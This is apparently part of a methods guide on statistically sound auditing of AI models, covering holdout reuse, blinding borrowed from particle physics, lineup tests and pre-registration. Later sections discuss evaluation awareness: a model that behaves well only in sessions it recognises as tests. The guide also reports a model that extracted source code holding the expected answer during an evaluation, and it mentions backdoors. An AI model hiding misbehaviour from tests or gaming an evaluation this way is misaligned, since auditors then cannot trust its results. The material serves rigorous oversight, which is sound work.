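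The held-out check stopped only about two thirds to three quarters of these false discoveries. Ten points is a small difference for so few questions, and the check does not test for significance. If 60 held-out questions are split into two equal groups and half the answers are wrong, chance alone produces a difference that large in the expected direction about a quarter of the time. A 5% significance test on the held-out questions, corrected for the number of candidates, would have limited false confirmations on LongBench v2 to about 1.2% (5% of 23%), but it would also have confirmed fewer real patterns.

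The decoys don't seem to offer any advantage here. On the linked tables, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six properties as JANUS, and, like JANUS, it confirmed none on either benchmark. Repantis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown JANUS to be better.

### Why "nothing confirmed" is weak evidence

To measure power, Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same size in which one property was really linked to errors. Each property applied to about half the questions. The error rate was 40% on questions without that property and higher on questions with it.

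| Size of audit | Confirmed if the true difference is 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A model that made errors on 55% of one kind of question and 40% of the rest would therefore pass more than nine audits out of ten without anyone confirming the pattern. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a fault. If an audit the size of the MuSiQue one then confirms no pattern, the auditor should still put the chance at about 48%.

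A positive result from an audit this small isn't very convincing either. At the LongBench v2 size, a real 15-point pattern had a 3.8% chance of confirmation, while an audit with no real pattern had an 8.5% chance of confirming something. (The two simulations used different properties, so this comparison is rough.)

More data would help. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of held-out questions needed to pass the final check with a chosen probability:

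n ≈ z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)],

where δ is the true difference, c is the minimum difference, p₀ is the error rate without the property, π is the share of questions with the property, and z is 0.84 for a probability of 80%. With a true difference of 15 points, a minimum of 10, an error rate of 40% and equal groups, this gives about 280 held-out questions. If only 5% of questions have the property, it gives about 1,470. Neither number allows for the chance that the discovery stage misses the pattern.

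Collecting more data will not make the method reliably detect differences below the minimum. If the true difference is 8 points and the minimum is 10, a larger held-out set gives a more accurate estimate, which is more likely to fall below 10. Setting the minimum therefore means choosing which faults the audit will report, and an auditor who cares about smaller ones has to lower it.

Even a very large audit of this kind would cover only the properties on the list. If the model fails on questions about drug doses and no listed property identifies those questions, JANUS can't find the failure. JANUS also needs a standard for what counts as an error, which in the experiment was whether the model returned the right code, so it doesn't work for kind-unknown audits.

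The result also depends on the split. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 200 different splits, JANUS confirmed the property of needing three lookups in all 200, but it confirmed the combination of that property with an indirect question and confusable rows in only 132. An auditor who could try several splits and report one could often choose whether that combination appeared in the results, so the auditor has to fix the split in advance.

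### Using held-out data more than once

If a candidate narrowly fails on the held-out data, auditors will be tempted to adjust its definition and test it again on the same data, but the new definition would then depend on that data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading reused held-out data can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip. Nothing could predict the labels, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated noticeably with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, even though the analyst had used those data only to check individual variables, which many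 people would consider careful practice.

Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data.

1. The analyst asks about a quantity, such as the model's error rate on some group of questions.
2. The algorithm compares its value on the search data with its value on the held-out data, using a slightly randomised tolerance.
3. If the two agree, the algorithm returns the value from the search data, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
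4. If they disagree, it returns the held-out value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst can ask very many questions this way, because only disagreements use up the budget. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points. The tolerance was also smaller than the mathematical proof requires. An auditor with 1,000 held-out transcripts, a tenth as many as in this experiment, may not be able to accept that loss of accuracy.

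A simpler approach is to reveal only whether each candidate passed. Suppose the auditor allows ten tests and stops at the first pass. Each later test then takes place only if all earlier ones failed, so the search data and the auditor's method determine in advance which ten tests could take place. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the chance of any false confirmation below 5%. If the auditor continues after a pass, later tests can depend on which earlier ones passed. There are then up to 1,023 possible tests, and dividing the 5% equally leaves only about 0.005% for each. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check the result on the same benchmark. Its method reveals only decisions and divides the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions.

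Public leaderboards have the same problem, because competitors submit again and again to the same hidden test set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes releasing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. With k submissions and n test cases, the error in the best score is then at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the leaderboard reveals every score almost exactly, as the competition site Kaggle did, a simple attack can produce an error of order √(k/n). The attacker submits sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test cases, the combined answers should appear about 61% accurate, although they are no better than guessing on new cases.

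In practice, reuse has often done less harm than this. When researchers built new test sets for two long-used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. Improvements on the old test sets also largely carried over to the new ones, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does less harm because researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following Blum and Hardt's rule.

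This result is less reassuring for audits because it assumes a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria that users can weight as they like, so many different submissions can count as the best. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is around that logarithm, the size needed grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

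They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. When the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score, the attack produced a false winner, which ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones, in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the attacker received scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had dominated. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But an audit with 30 dimensions of behaviour provides plenty of feedback, and a developer who retrains a model to fix the confirmed faults has used the held-out data too, so the next audit needs new cases.

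### Screening first, then a targeted test

Physicists apply the same principle to whole experiments. The ATLAS Collaboration (2018) explains in *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* that its search, introduced in the previous section, can only identify candidates.

The search covered more than 100,000 regions of the 2015 data. A region would become a candidate if simulations without new particles produced something as extreme less than 5% of the time. Several smaller excesses could also qualify together. One excess with a local p-value below 0.0001 was not enough, because about 15% of the simulations had one somewhere, but three in different classes of collision would qualify, because only about 2% of the simulations had them.

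The physicists planned to re-examine any candidate on the original data first, with a better estimate of the background, because many apparent excesses come from errors in the simulation. Splitting the data can't detect these errors alone. A candidate that survived would then get a targeted test on a new dataset of similar or larger size. No region qualified for follow-up.

Grosso and colleagues recommend a global significance of three sigma for nominating a candidate and five sigma for confirming it on fresh data. They also want the search to give some indication of why it flagged a region, so that physicists don't waste a full follow-up on a flaw in the simulation. Similarly, an auditor who has only an anomaly score for each transcript can't write a targeted test, because they don't know what was odd.

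The rule is less of a burden for an AI auditor than for a physicist, who may have to wait years for more collisions, because an auditor can often run the model again. Suppose the false claims about tests occur in 0.6% of the new model's sessions, compared with a known rate of 0.2% in the reference model. A test at the 5% level detects the increase about 55% of the time with 1,000 held-out sessions, and more than 99% of the time with 5,000 fresh ones. The auditor can also concentrate the new sessions on the tasks where the fault seemed to occur, as long as the reference model gets the same tasks.

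A finding doesn't need to be confirmed on held-out data when the question is only whether something happened. If a transcript shows an agent breaking into another company's servers, and the server logs match, the finding stands even if the held-out data contains no similar case. Confirmation is needed for claims about patterns, such as that a model does something more often than its predecessor or fails more on one kind of input.

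## Hiding information from analysts, judges and the model

An auditor who tests a finding on held-out transcripts still has to decide how to treat sessions that crashed halfway or are near-copies of one another, and whether the model claimed to have run a test in sessions where that is debatable. Each decision could reasonably go either way, so knowing the result could bias it, just as seeing the scores could bias the choice of threshold. Blinding hides the result, and anything that would reveal it, until the auditor has made these decisions.

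Physicists call the problem experimenter's bias. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of a cut, a limit that decides which collisions a measurement includes. Many cuts may give equally precise measurements, but each gives a slightly different result. A physicist who sees the result while choosing the cut can therefore shift the result by about as much as its statistical uncertainty. The bias can also affect when physicists stop looking for mistakes. If they stop once their result agrees with earlier measurements, any remaining errors stay in.

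This is hard to show for a single result, but groups of results can look suspicious. Roodman cites a set of measurements of the ratio of B meson lifetimes that agree with one another more closely than expected from their stated uncertainties. Agreement that close would happen by chance only 1.5% of the time.

### Four ways to blind a physics analysis

In an experiment published in 1933, F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which was proportional to the angle between his electron source and his detector. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Particle physicists took up blinding later. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, traces their use of it to Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks had made several corrections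 to its raw data and decided which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

If physicists know where a signal would appear, they can hide the data in that region. One experiment looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which standard theory did not predict, and it could have detected one such decay in 10¹¹. The decay would have appeared in a small, known range of two measured quantities, so the physicists hid all events in that range until they had fixed their cuts (the rules for which events to keep) and their estimate of the background. With so few events, adjusting a cut to remove two or three makes the upper limit on the decay rate misleadingly strict, and adjusting it to keep them can create a false signal. Physicists usually hide a slightly larger region than they need, so that they can also choose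 its final boundaries blind.

For precise measurements, they can hide the answer behind an offset. The KTeV experiment measured a very small asymmetry between matter and antimatter, and its software displayed

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C,

with the sign and the constant C chosen at random and kept secret. The physicists could see that a change to the analysis moved the result, but not in which direction or how close it was to the value they expected. They removed the offset one week before announcing the result.

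An auditor could do the same when estimating how much more often a new model makes false claims than an old one. Suppose the true difference is 0.4 percentage points, the secret sign is −1 and C is 2.7. The software shows 2.3. After the auditor excludes the crashed sessions, it shows 2.1, and the auditor can't tell whether the new model now looks better or worse. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) notes that physicists don't use offsets for significance tests, so this method suits an audit that measures the size of a known problem better than one that tests whether a problem exists.

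A graph can reveal a result even when the number is hidden. The BaBar experiment compared how B mesons and their antiparticles decay, and a plot of the decay times would have shown the rough size and direction of any difference, so the team flipped one of the two distributions and shifted the time axis by a secret amount. They also couldn't draw the fitted curve over the data, so they plotted only the gaps between the curve and the data. Later they found that plotting the sum of the two distributions hid the difference just as well.

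BaBar's members had reservations about blinding at first, but it became their standard method. They presented and reviewed analyses before unblinding, so reviewers had to judge them without knowing the answer, and analysts could still make changes in response. The result stayed hidden until a review committee or a wider group of analysts was satisfied.

A third approach is to develop the analysis on simulated data and add the real data only when every step is fixed. This prevents analysts from choosing selection criteria that happen to capture upward fluctuations, a practice that on average makes p-values too small and signals too large. But simulations can miss problems in the real data, so physicists also use control samples, such as real events that fail one of the requirements for a signal. They often find miscalibrations or unexpected sources of background in these samples. An AI auditor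 could use an older model's transcripts in the same way. The method relies on people not looking at the hidden data, which can be difficult in a large collaboration because one group's control sample may be another group's signal.

Finally, analysts can open a small part of the real data early, use it to settle the procedure, and then apply that procedure to the rest. They have to leave the opened part out of the final result. Opening more data is more likely to reveal a problem but leaves less for the blind analysis. If an auditor opens 100 of 2,000 transcripts, a formatting error that affects 1% of sessions has a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

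According to Lyons, physicists have an unwritten rule that nobody changes anything between unblinding and publication unless it would be stupid not to. As an example of the exception, he imagines a search for dark matter in which every candidate event appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Similarly, an auditor might find that every flagged session came from one server that was cutting off the model's answers. Correcting that is sensible, but readers should get both the original and corrected results.

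### Chekanov's objection

These methods work best when analysts know what they are looking for. Chekanov (2021) argues in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* that strict blinding is often unsuitable for searches for the unexpected. He distinguishes four types of blinding.

| Type | What analysts know beforehand | What they hide | After unblinding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
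| A | Accurate predictions of background and signal, or an equally large control sample | The signal region | They publish the result without changes | The Higgs boson |
| B | Much the same as for A | The signal region, at first | They allow further checks and changes | A structure reported by the BES III experiment |
| C | A rough estimate of the background | The signal region, often apart from a small opened part | They check any deviation extensively | Many searches at the Large Hadron Collider |
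| D | Only the general shape of the background | Often nothing, but they use selections set by other groups | They check extensively before claiming anything | Early evidence for the top quark |

Chekanov thinks type A is rarely realistic. It works best with several independent teams, but usually a single team does most of the work and can easily look at the hidden region. If that team finds something extraordinary, it will have to do further checks before it can publish, and those checks are no longer blind.

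His main argument is that, for some common searches, physicists can predict the background only to within a few percent, but they are looking for bumps smaller than a few tenths of a percent. Suppose a region contains a million collisions. Random variation is about 1,000 collisions, while a 2% error in the predicted background is 20,000, or 20 standard deviations. Unblinding would show a huge discrepancy whether or not there was a new particle. The analysts would have to check it after seeing the data anyway, having already spent a long time on simulations.

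He therefore prefers type D for these searches, in which analysts look directly at simple distributions, such as the combined mass of two jets of particles, and check anything unusual thoroughly. They use cuts recommended by specialist groups outside the search instead of choosing their own. Chekanov adds that physicists discovered the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without blinding of types A to C, and that traditional blinding has produced no unexpected discoveries beyond the standard theory in recent decades. He also suggests that analysts agree on a type of blinding in advance and describe it when they publish.

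The argument about background seems right, and it applies even more to AI models, because nobody can predict their normal behaviour to within a few percent. Blinding only removes bias from people's choices. It would not have reduced Araz and Spannowsky's false excess of 46 sigma, which came from a mismatch in the reference data.

Chekanov's historical argument is weaker. Theorists had predicted the W boson, the gluon and the top quark, so those discoveries don't show that looking directly is a good way to find the unexpected. A surprisingly high rate of certain electron-proton collisions, another of his examples, is better evidence. The lack of unexpected discoveries may just mean that there was nothing unexpected within reach. He also acknowledges that it is hard to know how many false discoveries blinding has prevented, since physicists rarely publish them.

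Checking for errors after seeing the results can also introduce bias. Physicists who see a strange excess will look for errors until they explain it or run out of ideas, but those who see the expected smooth curve will probably stop looking. So they tend to remove errors that create an excess and leave errors that hide one. Similarly, a developer that audits its own model could explain away the flagged transcripts one at a time and never recheck the others. To limit this bias, an auditor can write down the checks beforehand and also apply them to some unflagged transcripts.

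Roodman notes that when analysts search for a particle of unknown mass, there is no single region of the data to hide from them, though he thinks such searches might be the most vulnerable to bias. He suggests that analysts could at least fix their cuts before searching for bumps if the background can be estimated separately.

Exploratory analysis is still legitimate if a targeted test on independent data follows, as Grosso and colleagues recommend. An auditor can search freely, much as in type D, and then use strict blinding for the confirmatory test, once the fault has been named.

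### GAME and the lineup

There is also a way to blind the search itself without naming a failure. It uses the same idea as GAME, the program that mixed a real histogram with a hundred simulated ones. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, describes how his colleague Gerry Lynch used it:

1. A physicist arrives with a histogram that seems to show a 4-sigma peak.
2. Lynch draws a smooth curve through the data, on the assumption that the peak is due to chance.
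3. The program generates 100 histograms from this curve and prints them with the real one on a random page.
4. Lynch and the physicist walk around the department, asking people to pick the most surprising histogram.

People often picked one of the simulated histograms. If the curve is right and the peak is due to chance, the real histogram is one of 101 similar ones, so a person who hasn't seen it has about a 1% chance of picking it.

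Rosenfeld wanted to know how many deceptive bumps a typical histogram could produce, but he couldn't calculate it because no formula describes how physicists look for bumps. A histogram with 40 bins has 40 places for a bump one bin wide, 39 for a bump two bins wide, and so on. Physicists also try to enhance a promising bump with further cuts, but sensibly ignore many of the narrowest bumps. GAME avoids this calculation by having physicists apply the same judgement to histograms with no real peak.

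*Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a general method called the lineup, after the police procedure. The analyst generates datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, plots them, and hides the plot of the real data among the simulated plots. If a viewer picks the real plot, that is evidence against the null hypothesis. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) show readers six plots of cancer deaths, one real and five simulated without any geographical pattern, and ask them to spot the real one. A guess would be right one time in six, so a correct choice by one reader is only weak evidence.

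This method can give a valid test without specifying in advance what it tests for. Buja and colleagues treat a plot as a collection of tests, one for each feature that a viewer might notice, such as a curve, a gap or a cluster. Nobody can list every feature, but no list is needed, because the viewer's reactions to the simulated plots show how often any feature at all causes a false alarm. The method therefore controls the familywise error rate for the whole collection. A viewer who picks the real plot can also say what looked odd, which gives the failure a name.

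They also suggest a practice exercise called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test, in which the analyst looks only at simulated plots to learn how much apparent structure randomness can produce.

### One model among twenty

An AI audit can use a lineup, in which someone who takes no part in the judging gives the same prompts to the audited model and 19 comparison models and collects the transcripts. They remove the names, number the models at random, and ask a blinded auditor to pick the odd one out.

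If nothing is wrong with the audited model and the 20 models are exchangeable, any number the auditor picks has a 1/20 chance of belonging to the audited model, whatever the auditor was looking for. Picking the audited model therefore gives a p-value of 5%, or 10% if the rules let the auditor name two suspects.

Adding auditors reduces the p-value less than it would if their picks were independent. If three auditors independently picked the audited model out of 20, the p-value would be 1/8,000. But even if nothing is wrong, one of the 20 models will happen to be the strangest, and all three auditors may notice it. If they always agree, the p-value is still 1/20.

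The amount an auditor can read is another limit. With 2,000 transcripts per model, the lineup would contain 40,000, so the auditor might read 100 from each model. If a fault appears in 0.5% of the audited model's transcripts, the sample has only a 39% chance of containing it. Even an auditor who always recognised the fault, and guessed when the sample didn't contain it, would pick the right model only about 42% of the time. Showing the auditor each model's ten highest-scoring transcripts may work better, provided that the score wasn't fitted to the comparison models.

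In a lineup, the auditor also has to pick a model even if nothing is wrong with any of them. If the auditor instead reads each model's transcripts separately and raises an alarm only when something seems wrong, the alarms about the comparison models show how easily that auditor raises them. If the auditor raises an alarm about the audited model and about three of the 19 others, the p-value is 4/20, which is no reason to worry. This procedure resembles the Rorschach exercise, except that the real model is included and the auditor doesn't know which one it is.

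Finding 19 exchangeable models is the hard part, because nobody can simulate a sound language model. The main substitutes each have a problem.

| Comparison models | Why the audited model might stand out with nothing wrong | What the lineup can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Older models from the same developer | It is newer and more capable | Faults that the older models share |
| Models from other developers | It has a recognisable style | Faults common across the industry |
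| The same model trained 19 more times with different random numbers | It shouldn't, if every run follows the same procedure | Faults caused by the shared data or training method |
| Copies of one starting model, each given different extra training | Its extra training data cover different topics | Faults already in the starting model |

The repeated training runs come closest to being exchangeable, but they would be extremely expensive for a large model. They would also detect only something peculiar to one run, such as a backdoor added to the release version. The extra-training comparison is much cheaper and could help an auditor who suspects a particular dataset.

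An auditor comparing conditions rather than models can avoid the problem with paired runs, like the earlier sessions with different notes about monitoring. For each of 20 scenarios, a blinded judge gets the two transcripts in random order, without the notes, and guesses which one was unmonitored. If the note makes no difference, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and 15 or more correct guesses out of 20 would happen only about 2% of the time.

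### Who can be blinded

Several people can bias an audit, and so can the model. Hiding information from one of them does nothing about the others.

| Who | What to hide | What this prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Which scores belong to the audited model | Choosing exclusions or thresholds to suit a result | Differences in length or format reveal the labels |
| Judge | The model's name, the anomaly score and other judges' verdicts | Finding faults because they expect them | The model's style or its own statements reveal its name |
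| Developer | The prompts, the score and the held-out cases | Training the model to pass this particular audit | The developer runs the model and keeps a log of the prompts |
| Model | The fact that the session is a test | Good behaviour that appears only in tests | Unrealistic details reveal the test |

The word "blinded" is not very informative on its own, because there are so many combinations of who can be blinded and to what. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials advise against even "double-blind", which can refer to different pairs of people, and ask researchers to state who was blinded to what. Auditors could easily do the same in their reports.

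Analysts can be blinded before the audit starts. Junk and Lyons describe how large physics collaborations assign calibration to separate groups, and everyone has to use those groups' results. This makes it harder for someone who wants a particular result to get it by adjusting the calibration. Similarly, one team could build the anomaly score without knowing which model it will be used on.

Even when the model's name is hidden, a judge who receives only flagged transcripts knows that all of them are suspicious. Suppose the auditor takes the six highest-scoring transcripts from the audited model and the six highest-scoring from a reference model, shuffles them, and asks a judge which contain a fault. The judge picks four from the audited model and one from the reference model. If the two sets were equally good, a split at least this uneven against the audited model would happen about 12% of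 the time, so the result is only weak evidence of a difference. A judge who had read only the audited model's six transcripts would have reported that most were faulty.

An AI judge is easier to blind than a person, because the auditor controls everything in its prompt and can start a new session for each transcript. The judge may still recognise a model from its style, particularly if the same developer made both. Removing names and other clues helps, but heavy editing could remove evidence, for example if the fault is that the model lies about its identity.

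The auditor can test the blinding by asking judges to guess which model wrote each transcript. Medical trials show why this is worth doing. In antidepressant trials, at least three quarters of patients could correctly guess whether they had received the drug, yet only 23 of 408 trials of chronic pain treatments reported any check of the blinding. A correct guess doesn't always mean that the blinding failed, because a patient may have noticed the drug working and a judge may have noticed a fault in the model. Asking judges for their reasons can help distinguish these cases from failed blinding.

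### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, much as a patient in a trial may behave differently if they know which treatment they are getting. The ability to distinguish tests from real use is called evaluation awareness. It can make a model look safer than it is, even if nobody makes a biased choice.

Suppose two models both misbehave in 1% of sessions they take to be real, and never in sessions they recognise as tests. The old model recognises half of the tests, and the new one recognises 90%. In 2,000 test sessions, the auditor should expect 10 cases of misbehaviour from the old model and two from the new one. With those counts, a one-sided significance test of whether the new model misbehaves less gives a p-value of about 2%. In real use, both models would misbehave about 20 times in 2,000 sessions, so the new model is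 better only at recognising tests.

The test sessions aren't exchangeable with real ones, so a larger audit would only make this false improvement look more certain. An anomaly score can't flag misbehaviour that doesn't occur during the test, although a score based on activations might detect signs that the model has recognised the test.

A model doesn't have to be very good at recognising tests to hide a fault. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and the model recognises 90% of tests but also mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests. Fewer than 2% of the sessions it flags as tests really are tests. But if it behaves well in every session it flags, it hides 90% of its misbehaviour from the auditor and still misbehaves at its usual rate in 95% of real sessions.

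To measure evaluation awareness, an auditor can mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model which are which. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the model can't tell them apart. The result depends heavily on how realistic the tests are, so a figure from somebody else's tests is of limited use. Asking during a session could make the model suspect it is being tested, so it is safer to ask a separate copy afterwards.

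A model may also recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. The auditor can check whether it does act on it by giving the model the same scenarios with and without a clear statement that they are tests, then comparing its behaviour with the blinded pairs described above. If the behaviour changes, ordinary test results probably aren't reliable estimates of behaviour in real use. No change is mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised the tests in both conditions and ignored the statement.

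Making tests more realistic is easy for some tasks and very hard for others. An auditor with permission to reuse real users' questions can resend them word for word. If a question needs only one answer and the settings are the same, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from the original. For an agent, the auditor usually has to simulate websites, files and colleagues, any of which may hint that this is a test. An agent with tools can also search for hidden information, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during METR's evaluation when it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

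Comparing test sessions with transcripts from real use can show that a model behaves differently in the two settings, but can't easily show why. Real users ask different questions, make more mistakes and stay longer, so the model's behaviour might differ even if it never recognised a test. Differences are easiest to interpret when both settings use the same questions. This is rarely possible for long agent sessions, so the auditor has to sample real use directly, because a model that recognises tests would misbehave there.

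## Registering the audit plan before the run

Readers can't tell from an audit's final report whether the auditor fixed the threshold, the exclusions and the judges' instructions before or after seeing the results. Pre-registration lets them check, because the auditor writes down the whole plan before the run and deposits a dated copy where nobody can alter it unnoticed.

A registered medical trial has a named outcome, such as deaths from heart disease. An auditor looking for unnamed failures has no outcome to name, but can still register the procedure for deciding whether something unknown counts as an alarm.

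### What the plan has to fix

This is a sample entry for the audit of 2,000 transcripts.

| What to fix | Sample entry | What the auditor could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The release candidate whose weights file has the checksum 3f9a…, with the default system prompt | Switch to another version after a bad result |
| Inputs | 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from a pool of 20,000, one session each | Drop awkward scenarios |
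| Score | Mahalanobis distance at layer 20, fitted to 5,000 transcripts from the previous model | Pick the layer or detector with the preferred result |
| Reference data | 9,999 further transcripts from the previous model, on other scenarios from the pool | Remove or add unusual transcripts to move the threshold |
| Threshold | Flag a transcript if at most nine reference transcripts score as high (a p-value of at most 0.001), and raise an alarm at six flags | Move either number |
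| Scope of the search | This score and these transcripts only, with anything else labelled exploratory | Search further and report only the best find |
| Stopping rule | Run every scenario once, rerun crashed sessions once, then exclude and count them, and calculate no scores until the last session ends | Stop when the result looks good |
| Judges | Two people from outside the developer, who read the flagged transcripts mixed with as many from the previous model, without names or scores | Choose lenient or harsh judges |
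| After an alarm | The judges describe any fault in writing, the auditor tests for it in 5,000 fresh sessions, and the developer holds the release until then | Negotiate the consequence once everyone knows the result |

(A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code.)

If the two models behave alike, this plan has about a 2.7% chance of raising an alarm. That is higher than the 1.7% calculated earlier for six flags because the 9,999 reference transcripts are also a random sample. The difference behind an alarm may be harmless, so the auditor responds by reading transcripts and running a further test rather than issuing a verdict. The auditor should also register that some findings, such as a break-in that server logs confirm, need no threshold.

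The plan can set the question the judges answer and how they settle disagreements, but it can't define what they will accept as a fault. Once they have described a fault, the auditor makes a second dated entry before starting the fresh sessions. This entry can look like an ordinary medical study registration because the failure now has a name. It contains the definition of the fault, the comparison with the previous model and the significance level.

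Registration stops the auditor from changing the plan later without anyone noticing, and blinding keeps knowledge of the results from biasing the choices that people still have to make. A judge who knows which transcripts come from the new model can be harder on them while following the registered plan. If no plan was registered, a blinded auditor who dislikes the unblinded result can repeat the whole analysis with another score and report only the second attempt.

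### Committing before the model exists

An AI auditor can privately run a released model before registering a plan, whereas a medical researcher usually can't see the results before registering because the patients haven't had the treatment yet. The auditor could try 50 prompts for an AI judge, find one that gives the result they want, and register it as if they hadn't tested it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of the kinds of future model that qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the procedure is registered.

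They tested this with two questions whose true answers they knew. In one, a language model decided whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was 0%. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decided which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second day should have had fewer calories about 50% of the time. A dishonest researcher would want a higher number in both cases, to show that AI is taking over peer review or that a diet works.

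The study used 20 models from four companies and asked each question in 11 configurations. Some configurations pushed the model towards the desired answer, for instance by asking it to consider evidence that a review might be AI-written, or by describing the second day as a follow-up when healthier choices were likely. Others added worked examples, changed how randomly the model picks its words, or put ten cases into one prompt. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if its result was at least three percentage points above the true value.

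| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Result that counted as manipulated | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Models with at least one such configuration | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Combinations of model and configuration that were manipulated | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Of those, how many were also manipulated on the next model | 6 of 23 | 12 of 44 |

(The totals leave out models and configurations that gave too many unusable answers.)

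A researcher who could search all 11 configurations without registering one first would have got the false result on most models. When the researcher had to register a configuration that had produced the false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diaries. The failure rate was lower, but still at least 60%, when the researcher registered whichever configuration had worked best or most often before. It was at least 50% when only one company's models qualified, although some of those groups were very small.

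Not all of the remaining failures are due to manipulation. For the diaries, 24% of all combinations reached 53%, and those that had already worked on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, so searching the old model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new one. Most of the remaining false results came from the low threshold, which registration can't fix. With 100 answers, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 59%, and only two of the 184 diary results were that high. For the reviews, 12% of all combinations reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had already worked on one model, so some of the bias did carry over.

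Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering their experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations of question and configuration that had produced a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed to do so on Grok 4.20. Their plan didn't list GPT 5.4 among the models already tested, because it had only just come out. This small gap doesn't change the conclusion, since all five manipulations would have failed if they had started from the older GPT 5.3 instead. Readers can check this in the public results for every model.

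Waiting for a newer model would not alone have prevented false results. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then searched would have found two configurations that gave a false result for the reviews and three for the diaries. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one such configuration, and a real researcher could try far more than 11 configurations.

To check that the method still finds real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day had fewer calories more often. The next model detected this about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The method adds a delay, with a median of about ten days in their sample.

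In this experiment the language model was the measuring instrument, much like an AI judge in an audit. An auditor could copy the method exactly by committing to a judge that nobody has released yet. It is probably easier to develop the plan on the previous model and register it before the audited model exists. The evidence for either approach is indirect, because both questions in the experiment had yes-or-no answers and a known true value. An open question such as "is anything odd here?" leaves much more to the judge's interpretation, and a biased prompt might carry over to a new model more easily.

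### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Medicine has used registration for much longer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and all 25 published from 2000 onwards were.

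| | Before 2000, not registered | From 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

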